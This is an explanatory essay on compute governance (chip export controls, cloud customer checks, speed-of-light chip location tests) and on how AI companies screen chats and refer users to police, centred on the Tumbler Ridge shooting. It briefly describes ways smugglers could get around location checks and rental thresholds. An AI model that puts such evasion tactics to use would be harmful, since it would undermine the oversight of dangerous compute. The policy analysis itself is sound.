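DNA screening can catch biological attackers late, when they order the material. Proposals to monitor compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, start much earlier, with the chips that companies need to build a powerful model. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow its military use of AI. Researchers soon suggested using the chip supply to find out who was building dangerous models anywhere in the world.

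### Why chips are easier to control than software

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, and anyone can copy the first two. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern. Large training runs are hard to hide because they take thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Chips are physical goods, so sellers can refuse to supply them. Officials can count chips and measure what they do. Finally, a few firms dominate production. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

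In Bostrom's story, governments could not stop the easy bomb by confiscating glass and batteries. AI chips are more like enriched uranium, and Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the comparison. But the likeness is weaker once a developer has trained a model, because running one copy takes far fewer chips than training it, and anyone can copy a published or stolen model for almost nothing.

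### Counting operations

Many of the proposals use a threshold, a number of computing operations below which nobody has to report anything. A cloud company, which rents out computing power over the internet, can work out a customer's total from its billing records:

operations = chips × operations per chip per second × seconds

An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. A customer renting 25,000 of them gets 10^19 operations a second and would take 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold the US government chose in 2023. At $2 an hour for each chip, the rent would be about $140 million. Very few organisations can spend that much on one model, so almost no customers would reach the threshold.

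A computing threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer can build an equally capable model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, for about $17 million, and stay well below the threshold. Regular reviews can help the government manage the resulting trade-off but can't remove it. If the government lowers the threshold to keep up, it will monitor more ordinary companies and universities each year. If it raises the threshold to cover only the leading developers, it will no longer monitor models with abilities that were alarming a few years earlier.

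Developers and users can also make a model more capable after training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls these improvements "non-model gains". A user can let the model reason for longer, have it make many attempts or connect it to other software. With one such technique, a small open model performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A threshold based only on training compute does not count these gains. *Position* concedes that many of the most impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so training still limits what users can achieve. However, those limits rise as better models become freely available.

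### Checking the customers of cloud companies

The export controls of 2022 covered the sale of chips, but a Chinese company could still rent them through the cloud. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, opposed a complete ban on such rentals because they thought a ban would send customers to non-American suppliers. They proposed know-your-customer checks like those banks do. Cloud companies would verify who their largest customers were, keep records, and report any of those customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government.

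Egan and Heim saw an advantage in renting out computing power over selling chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can take back an exported chip. They also argued that the scheme required no sacrifice of privacy, since cloud companies already know how much computing each customer uses. That is nearly true of the amounts, but less so of the identity records and government profiles. The scheme also has a large gap, because some of the biggest AI developers own their data centres and don't rent from cloud companies. Egan and Heim suggested that these developers could keep records on themselves.

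President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a specialised model may be dangerous without being large. The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report them.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including somebody renting a small server for a website. To do that, the companies would first have had to establish which of their customers were foreign. The reporting requirement was much narrower and would have covered only foreign customers who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

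Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Part of the legal basis for the identity checks remained, because they also rested on an order that Trump had signed the day before he left office in 2021. In June 2026 Goemans and colleagues still described customer checks by cloud companies as a proposal, and noted that one think tank had judged them incompatible with privacy rules. This objection is strong against the draft rule, which covered individuals with no connection to AI, but much weaker against a check on customers who spend tens of millions of dollars, because nearly all of them are companies.

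### Renting chips from abroad

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains why the export controls did not cover rentals for so long. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014.

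The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped the total computing power of the AI chips that many countries could import. According to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025), the cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 50,000 H100s, and a government could get up to twice as many by promising to protect them. Under the rule, cloud companies were also supposed to treat certain foreign training jobs as a warning sign. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

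Its replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them. Centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

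"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, which would cost roughly $13 million a year to rent and would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold is therefore far lower than Biden's. It also counts the capacity a customer can use, whether to train or run a model, which partly addresses the problem of non-model gains.

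The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites. A customer might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unrelated operators. Egan and Heim had foreseen this kind of evasion and wanted cloud companies to share information about it, with the government advising them on how to do so without breaking competition law.

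The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. This spares harmless businesses, but an operator that relies on the exemption has to find out what its customer's computers are doing, so a check on who owns the computers can become a check on how they are used.

### Chips that report their location

A customer check fails if the buyer lies and ships the chips elsewhere. The Senate Banking Committee published a June 2026 letter to Nvidia's general counsel and the chair of its board's audit committee, with questions about prosecutions over alleged smuggling to China. One case concerned alleged exports and attempted exports of $160 million in chips, and another concerned $510 million in diverted servers. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, describes location verification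 as a key proposal for enforcing the export controls.

The usual method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip takes at least one millisecond for every 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip sold to a data centre near Singapore answers a server there within five milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 20 milliseconds to answer.

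A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so the test is hard to fool unless the smuggler extracts the key and leaves it on a computer in Singapore. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because the network may be congested. The test also can't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent one that never left Singapore, so the government also wants to know about customers.

The bipartisan Chip Security Act was introduced in Congress in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location, and exporters to report signs that a chip had been diverted. By November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills the Senate was considering adding to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an investigation by MIT Technology Review. An industry association had called the requirements "potentially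 infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could of course meet the requirements.

Foreign governments may distrust chips that report to an American company. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer claims that one of its chips contained a backdoor. Nvidia replied that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, and policy experts warned that location checks would worry customers and might lead to more intrusive controls on the chip (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Supporters can answer that the bill did not require a kill switch to turn chips off remotely, and that a location check can confirm the country without revealing the building. Customers would still have to trust that a later software update won't add a kill switch or more precise tracking. The main commercial risk is therefore that cautious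 buyers in friendly countries choose Chinese chips instead.

Nvidia adopted location checks before any law required them. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that customers could use to monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States. By then the software covered more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of those Nvidia has sold. It locates chips using data from the servers and the delay in their replies, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

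In under a year, and without a vote, Nvidia had made a voluntary tool a condition of business for some customers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reported the change shortly before Nvidia's chief executive was due to appear before Congress. The tool still reveals very little about individuals, since a chip's location in a commercial data centre is not private in the way a telephone's location is.

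The proposals and rules differ widely in what they collect.

| Measure | Data collected | About whom | Who holds the data | What triggers a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal, 2023 | Identity and operations used | Cloud customers above a threshold | Cloud company | A match with a high-risk profile |
| Biden's order, 2023 (revoked) | Training plans, security, safety test results, and size and location of clusters | Developers above the threshold and owners of very large clusters | Commerce Department | Crossing the threshold |
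| Draft cloud rule, 2024 (unfinished when Biden's order ended) | Name, address, payment details, email, telephone number and IP addresses | Every foreign customer | Cloud company | A foreign customer trains a large model that could aid cyberattacks |
| Remote-access rule, 2026 (in force) | Headquarters, ownership and amount of computing power | Data-centre customers | Data centres and chip exporters | Supply above the threshold to a company from a listed country, which needs a licence |
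| Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025 (pending) | Location of each chip | Owners of exported chips | Exporter | Credible evidence of diversion or tampering |
| Fleet Intelligence, 2026 (in use) | Identity, location and condition of chips | Neoclouds outside the United States | The customer, through a portal that Nvidia hosts | A BIS audit |

### Large buyers or everyone's workloads

Most of these measures concern who has computing power and how much. A much more intrusive design would inspect what ordinary customers do with it. Goemans and colleagues describe two ways to do this, besides checking identities. Software could search customers' activity for signs of misuse, such as work on developing a pathogen, and keep the records only when misuse was fairly certain. Or it could ignore the content and look for unusual patterns of use, such as the sudden burst of computing that a search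 for software flaws might need.

Suppose a cloud company has a million customers who run AI models, and ten of them are planning attacks. Its software detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, or about 1,000 harmless customers. If staff investigate every flag, they will read the private records of about 1,000 innocent customers to find nine attackers. Goemans and colleagues think the methods look most promising in combination. Suppose staff open a flagged customer's records only if the customer's computing use has also jumped, which has happened for 2% of the flagged harmless customers and half of the flagged attackers. They will then read the records of about 20 innocent customers and find four or five attackers.

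That is a large improvement, but the company still misses half of the attackers, and its software scans everyone. The second signal may also be weaker than this example assumes. Large bursts of computing will become more common as more customers run AI agents for days at a time, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse will always need enough extra computing to stand out. They also question whether monitoring on the required scale would be legal or commercially viable. Hospitals and banks have contracts that forbid suppliers to look at their data, and many would leave a cloud company that did.

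Checks on the largest buyers avoid nearly all of this. If 50 of the million customers exceed the threshold, the company can assign someone to get to know each one. The largest cloud companies probably do this already for commercial reasons. Under the proportionality test, a government would find it hard to justify scanning a million workloads without first checking those 50 customers. It would have to show that the people it feared were not among them.

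Even the narrow design raises worries about trade secrets. A company's total computing use can reveal that it is about to finish a major model, and several cloud companies also develop AI and compete with their customers. The cloud company already has this information, but a reporting rule would also give it to officials and perhaps to other cloud companies.

### Proving compliance with one bit

Sastry and colleagues suggest that developers could in principle prove they had followed a rule while revealing as little as one bit of information, a single yes or no. Suppose a rule forbids training a model on the genomes of certain viruses without permission. During training, the developer's chips regularly record digital fingerprints of the data and the model, which are short codes that would change if anyone altered the originals. Later, a checking program that the developer and the regulator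 have both examined runs in a sealed part of the chip. It confirms that the fingerprints match, searches the data for the forbidden genomes, and sends the regulator a signed yes or no without sharing the data.

Some of the components already exist. Nvidia has sold AI chips with sealed processing, known as confidential computing, since the H100. But according to the 2024 paper, some of its ideas for governing compute still needed fundamental research, and two years later Goemans and colleagues wrote that inspecting confidential workloads might require further technical advances. They added that nobody had yet investigated the feasibility of cloud monitoring in depth. One-bit proofs were therefore still being researched in 2026, and a government could not rely on them to make a broad inspection law acceptable.

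A yes-or-no answer can also be sensitive. The answer to "Has this laboratory worked on bird flu?" may reveal a company's next vaccine, and a regulator who asks a thousand such questions learns a great deal. The method protects privacy only if somebody limits the questions. It works best for checking narrow rules, such as a requirement that a training run stay below 10^26 operations.

Whoever sets the questions or decides which customers to cut off also gains power over a resource that much of the economy now needs. A government could also use the instant cut-off that Egan and Heim valued against its critics. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the main risks of governing compute. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, using controls only where acting after the harm would be too late, reviewing the controls periodically, and adding procedural safeguards. One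 useful safeguard would be a right to appeal before being cut off. The exemption for small users probably matters most, because the government would then have no records on ordinary customers to misuse.

### Attackers who need little computing power

That recommendation also limits what the monitoring can catch. Renting one H100 for a week provides about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/400,000 of the 2023 threshold, which can be enough to adapt a small open model to a new purpose. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that specialised models with dangerous abilities may need little compute. Lowering the threshold far enough to include such models would mean checking millions of students, hobbyists and small companies. Controls on bomb ingredients face a similar difficulty when a household product contains enough of the chemical to make a bomb.

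Compute monitoring is better suited to finding organisations that train powerful models, or Chinese companies that rent restricted chips, than to finding individual attackers. The American rules in force in late 2026 mostly serve to find the Chinese companies. The extortionist and the state-backed hackers whom Anthropic reported in 2025 used Claude, which ran on computers that Anthropic owned or rented, rather than training their own models. Checking large buyers of computing power would have led officials to Anthropic, which they already knew about, while the evidence of the crimes was in the messages the attackers sent to Claude.

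## How AI companies monitor their users, 2023 to 2026

Messages to an AI service pass through the provider's computers, so the provider can check them. Companies do this partly to stop a model from giving people abilities they lack, such as the skill to break into a hospital's network. Refusing the request or closing the account removes much of that danger. But some users reveal plans to hurt people with weapons they already have, such as guns. Closing the account doesn't take away the weapon, so the company also has to decide whether to call the police. Most of the controversy in 2026 was about that decision.

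### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the usual process, in which automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. Some of these systems are classifiers, models trained to sort text into harmful and harmless, and others compare files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal images. The systems also look for patterns across an account, because a message that seems harmless alone may be worrying in light of earlier ones. The chatbot itself may also refuse to answer.

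A trained reviewer then reads the flagged conversation in context and either dismisses it, bans the user or passes it on. Users can appeal bans. A few cases go to a fuller investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

In August 2025, OpenAI told users that it could refer threats against others to the police (CADE Project, *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*). OpenAI said at the time that it did not refer users who talked about harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy. It has since begun alerting some parents when their teenager shows signs of acute distress, but it does not share the conversation with them.

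A shortage of reviewers can slow monitoring. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages.

Some classifiers work without anyone reading the user's messages, so a student blocked by mistake may be annoyed but isn't exposed to a human reviewer. Anthropic uses such classifiers to block dangerous biology answers as the model writes them. In early 2025 it reported that a test version raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and needed about 24% more computing.

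### What the companies keep

The main rules for consumer accounts, as the companies published them in 2025, differ considerably.

| | Ordinary chats | Deleted or unsaved chats | Flagged or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes them, with copies kept up to five years if the user allows training | Up to 30 days | Up to two years, and seven for the safety scores |
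| Google (Gemini) | 18 months unless the user changes the setting | Up to 72 hours if the user has turned off saved activity | Up to three years if a human reviewer has seen them |

OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors read chats to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters and, unless the user opts out, improve its models. Anthropic's staff cannot normally read a consumer's conversations unless the user sends them as feedback or the safety team needs them to enforce the company's rules. Google has reviewers, some of them contractors, read a sample of chats that it has separated from users' accounts. Deleting a chat does not delete a reviewer's copy, and Google warns people not to type anything confidential.

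Business customers often get stronger privacy terms than individual users. OpenAI keeps most logs from companies that build on its models for up to 30 days, and some approved customers can choose to have none kept. A hospital that uses OpenAI's models to ask about an illness may therefore have more privacy than a patient who asks ChatGPT about it at home.

Courts can override these limits. In May 2025 a US judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted, although those users were not involved in the dispute. The duty lasted until September.

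### Finding patterns in bulk

In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a less intrusive monitoring method. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups with too few people, and a final check removes any remaining private details. An analyst can see, for example, that many people want help with job applications, but not who they are. In a test on artificial conversations whose subjects Anthropic already knew, Clio recovered the right pattern 94% of the time.

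Clio helped expose a network of accounts that was producing search-engine spam, though each message had looked harmless on its own. Anthropic then cut off the accounts, so staff can evidently trace a group back to the accounts in it during a safety investigation. Clio also showed that other classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers for pasting in their own CVs and *Dungeons & Dragons* players for discussing combat.

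The rule that protects privacy also limits what Clio can find, because one person planning a murder does not form a group. Clio is better suited to catching organised abuse and measuring how often the other classifiers are wrong than to finding a lone attacker.

### Identity in return for access

Companies can also vet users before giving them access to risky capabilities. Anthropic reserves Mythos, the less restricted version of its leading model, for vetted organisations. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals who verify their identity use its models for work that might otherwise look like an attack. OpenAI has a separate scheme for life scientists.

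Identity checks for sensitive security work are a chokepoint, because the company can ask a few thousand specialists who they are without checking everyone else. A request to find flaws in a bank's software is alarming from an anonymous account but routine from a firm the bank has hired. However, the check attaches a real name to a record of sensitive work, and it favours people with employers over students and independent researchers, who find many software flaws. It is also weak against insiders, as the select agent rules for dangerous pathogens were if the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist, carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

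### What the threat reports contain

OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had described more than 40 networks. In May 2024 it reported on five influence campaigns, two of them Russian and one Iranian, and concluded that none had meaningfully increased its audience by using OpenAI's services. In August 2024 the company banned accounts behind another Iranian campaign, which had written articles and social media comments about the American presidential election. Most of the posts attracted little or no response. Google reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers from over 20 countries had tried Gemini, mostly to save time on familiar tasks. In November 2025 it described malicious software that queried AI models while running. Anthropic's 2025 reports described the cases of the extortionist and the Chinese state-backed hackers already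 mentioned.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned romance scammers, people posing as law firms or US officials, and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement (Reuters, *From dating scams to fake lawyers*, 2026). According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user also asked it to edit status reports, from which OpenAI learned of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" state effort to suppress dissent through surveillance and harassment.

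These cases are good evidence that monitoring finds organised fraud, propaganda and hacking, but much weaker evidence of how well it works overall, because the companies choose which cases to publish. Their reports generally omit how many accounts the software flagged, how many conversations staff read and how many of the flagged users were harmless, and nobody can count the attackers the companies missed. A similar problem arose in 2013, when American officials said that surveillance had helped disrupt 54 plots. An outside board was able to check that claim against the government's files, but no such board has read the AI companies' files.

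The EU's Digital Services Act requires somewhat more disclosure. Online services must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. OpenAI produced its *Transparency Report 2025* under that law, and the report covers ChatGPT and its search feature. However, a general error rate cannot show how often a classifier for violence flags crime novelists.

### One billion users

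Suppose one billion people use a service and 100 of them are planning grave harm. A classifier catches 95% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else. It flags 95 planners and about 100,000 harmless people, so the chance that a flagged person is a planner is

95 ÷ (95 + 100,000) ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000. The invented police check at the start of this history gave the same result with ten times the rate of false positives, because plotters were ten times more common there.

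A second review makes it more likely that a person reported to the police is a planner. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the planners they read about and wrongly pass on 1% of the harmless users to investigators. Of the people passed on, investigators then recognise 90% of the planners and wrongly report 5% of the harmless users to the police.

| Stage | Planners | Harmless people | Planners as a share |
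|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Passed on by a reviewer | 86 | 1,000 | 1 in 13 |
| Reported to the police | 77 | 50 | 3 in 5 |

At 20 minutes a conversation, the first review would take about 19 full-time readers, which a large company can easily afford. The harm to privacy would be much greater than the expense. Strangers would read the conversations of 100,000 harmless people, over 1,000 for every planner the classifier caught, and 50 people would have to explain themselves to the police. Many of the conversations would be unusually private, since a classifier for violence would tend to pick out people who are angry, frightened or ill.

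These assumptions are optimistic. The reviewer reads the same text as the classifier, so a thriller writer flagged by mistake may well look like a planner to the reviewer too. The error rate may also apply to each conversation instead of each user. If each user has 100 conversations a year, an error rate of 0.01% would produce 10 million mistaken flags, and the company would need about 1,850 reviewers. It would probably raise the classifier's threshold instead and miss more planners.

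### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Five of the victims were students and one was an educational assistant at the local secondary school. Police alleged that about 25 more people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

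Ten days later, The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) revealed that OpenAI had known of her. Its abuse detection had identified her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", a phrase quoted in Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to tell the police, according to the law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, which draws on the Journal's report. Managers decided against it. OpenAI banned the account, and she later opened a second one.

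OpenAI's rule at the time required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others before the company would report a user to police. According to Global News, the company said it had not identified "credible or imminent planning" and contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting. It also argued that reporting people too readily can cause distress.

The software and the reviewers had therefore both flagged her. Scanning more people would have made no difference, just as more customs data would not have helped Norway's security police, who already had the Oslo bomber's name. If OpenAI failed, it was in where it set the threshold for reporting a user to the police. It is also unclear what the police would have done with a report. They had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned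 them. They might have looked again, or they might have added the report to a file they already had.

Whether the threshold was too high depends on how many other accounts looked equally alarming, which OpenAI has not published. Suppose there were 1,000 and only one user went on to kill eight people. If a police visit had a one-in-four chance of preventing that attack, reporting all 1,000 would save two lives on average, worth $10 million if each life is valued at $5 million. Subtracting $2,000 for each visit leaves $8 million, so reporting them all is worthwhile unless the visits do more than about $8,000 of harm per innocent person. A polite conversation at the door probably does less harm than that, but armed officers confronting somebody in a mental health crisis could easily do more.

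### What changed afterwards

Later that February, OpenAI told Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, in a letter that it had already changed its rules for referrals, and promised to strengthen them further. Global News reported that OpenAI had made the threshold more flexible because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would have reported the account under the new rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

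OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, which is now a substantial number, but it gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). With hundreds of millions of users, that is at most about one referral per million users each quarter. This suggests that OpenAI still reports very few people, but it does not show whether they are the right ones. OpenAI also announced that it would withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers, even those who show no violent intent. It plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

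Canada's law has changed much less. The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reported that British Columbia had asked for a requirement that AI companies report violent content to the police, but that the bill did not include one. The federal culture minister, Marc Miller, preferred guidelines. In September the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked for a change to the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat report* (2026).

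The bill would give large social media platforms and major chatbots a legal duty of care and make them submit safety plans to a new regulator. On 5 December it was still in committee, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Social media platforms would have to bar children under 16 until the regulator approved their plans. Most adults would pass the age check based on their search and posting history, but people who seemed close to 16 would need photo identification or a face scan. The Tumbler Ridge killer was too old for the ban to have affected her. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, objected that restricting access does not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour from a user of any age.

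The courts may be the first to settle whether OpenAI should have alerted police. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more in one week around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 21 September, alleging that the company's reviewers had recommended telling the RCMP and that its leaders refused. No court has tested these claims. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that OpenAI wants the earlier cases heard in British Columbia, partly because they concern local policing, mental health care and gun rules.

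The public still has no authenticated record of the conversations. OpenAI refused to give them to the provincial government. The province's privacy commissioner asked for information in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September. The Canadian Press reported in October that OpenAI had asked a court to review the order. A company has good reason to resist handing over chats on request, but OpenAI's refusal also prevents outsiders from judging its own decision.

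### A ratchet driven by lawsuits

The aftermath fits the surveillance ratchet only in part. The shooting led to public anger, and OpenAI promised to report more people. But OpenAI says it had loosened its rules several months before February, so the shooting did not start the change. Ten months later, Parliament had passed no new reporting duty, despite plenty of demand for one. It is also too early to observe the last stage, in which the danger fades and the monitoring stays.

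There is still good reason to expect that stage. OpenAI faces 37 lawsuits from families and survivors over one report it did not make. Someone it wrongly reports may never learn why the police came, and would struggle to prove much financial loss. A cautious company lawyer will therefore recommend more reports. Higgs's account relies on bureaus and contractors that benefit from a programme, but fear of liability could have the same effect here even if nobody wants the programme to grow. Company rules also have no sunset clause, and no legislator has to vote to keep them.

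### The case for more monitoring

In May 2026, police in Florida arrested a 25-year-old man after OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. An officer who read two months of his messages thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which cites USA Today. The 21-year-old woman had also kept many threatening messages. The man pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation. Nobody can know whether he would have killed her, but he had kept contacting her after the breakup, and police learned from the chats how far his plans had gone.

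A provider may be the only one who learns of such a plan, and people evidently confide in chatbots even though the companies have said they may call the police. Monitoring can also let a company restrict other users less. If Anthropic can recognise the few users assembling a weapon, it has less need to block everyone else's biology questions. Owen and Hayes (2026) argued for bringing chatbots under public regulation immediately in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo sent two weeks after the shooting. Public rules would at least replace the thresholds each company sets for itself. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) noted that Anthropic had reported two conversations to police within six weeks without a published threshold for either. One of those users had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive.

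### The case against

The law professor Michael Geist (michaelgeist.ca, 2026) opposed making companies liable for failing to report private conversations, because liability would encourage them to monitor all users more closely. The people most likely to avoid asking a chatbot sensitive questions under such monitoring include those with the most to gain from an answer. Someone may want to know whether a dose is lethal because a child has swallowed pills, or how the law treats hitting back at a violent husband. Studies of searches after the Snowden disclosures suggest that the average effect would be modest, but chatbot users often reveal much more than a search term does.

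Chats also lack the legal protection given to conversations with professionals. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case were not privileged, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to the authorities. A policy that lets a company report users to the police can therefore weaken confidentiality even for users who have threatened nobody.

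Governments also demand stored conversations. OpenAI's figures, from its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* and *Trust & transparency*, show a steep rise in these demands.

| Requests received | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For account details and other non-content data | 224 | 620 |
| For the content of chats | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

The numbers are still very small for a service of this size, and some of the growth must reflect a growing number of users. In the earlier period OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests, so it does not grant every request. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury before the company discloses data. These safeguards depend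 on the company's judgement and on the laws of the countries making the requests, but OpenAI cannot disclose a chat that it has already deleted.

### Models that nobody monitors

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained model so that anyone can download it. People who run one on their own computers send no messages to a provider, so no provider has logs to read or accounts to ban. The developer also cannot withdraw copies that people already have. If users rent the computer, a cloud company might notice misuse, but cloud-level checks on what customers do remain mostly proposals.

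Monitoring therefore loses the most careful attackers first. Suppose half of the 100 planners in the example move to open models while nearly everyone else stays. The classifier then catches about 48 planners, half as many as before, and still flags 100,000 harmless people. Stricter monitoring could make this worse by giving more people a reason to leave, including harmless people who want to discuss an illness in private.

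But many dangerous people are not careful. The Tumbler Ridge killer and the man in Florida both used ordinary ChatGPT accounts, and so did people working for governments. The gap also matters less when the model doesn't make an attacker more capable. In those cases, a man who never mentions his plan to a monitored chatbot is no more dangerous than he would have been before chatbots existed, when there were no such conversations to monitor.

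For biology and hacking, the value of monitoring depends on how far open models lag behind the best commercial ones. If the gap is nine months, monitoring the users of a newly dangerous model gives society about nine months before unmonitored open models can do the same work. That time is useful if software companies use it to fix flaws and governments use it to prepare for outbreaks. Once open models have caught up, the original reason for monitoring everyone's questions about that subject is much weaker, and a company that wanted to keep its monitoring proportionate would review it then.

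## Which safeguards kept monitoring in proportion

An AI company can decide for itself how long to keep a conversation and when to call the police. Governments that monitored earlier threats usually faced some outside limits, which had mixed results. The table compares eleven measures as they stood in late 2026, or when they ended.

| Threat | What is monitored | Share of people affected | Who holds the data | Expiry date | Independent audit | Measured benefit | Outcome |
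|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | Irish republicans, later other political groups | Small | Police | None | Public inquiry, from 2015 | Several bombings prevented, by one historian's account | Grew |
| Hijacking | Passengers and bags, 1973 | All air passengers | Nobody | None | Academic studies | About 80% fewer attempts from US airports, with other measures | Grew after 2001, partly eased in 2025 |
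| Methamphetamine | US buyers of cold medicine | Buyers of one type of medicine | Pharmacies, later a shared system | None | Academic studies | 36% fewer laboratories found, no clear change in drug use | Grew, then eased in two states |
| Home-made bombs | EU buyers of listed chemicals | Small | Sellers, for 18 months | None | None | Not published | Grew |
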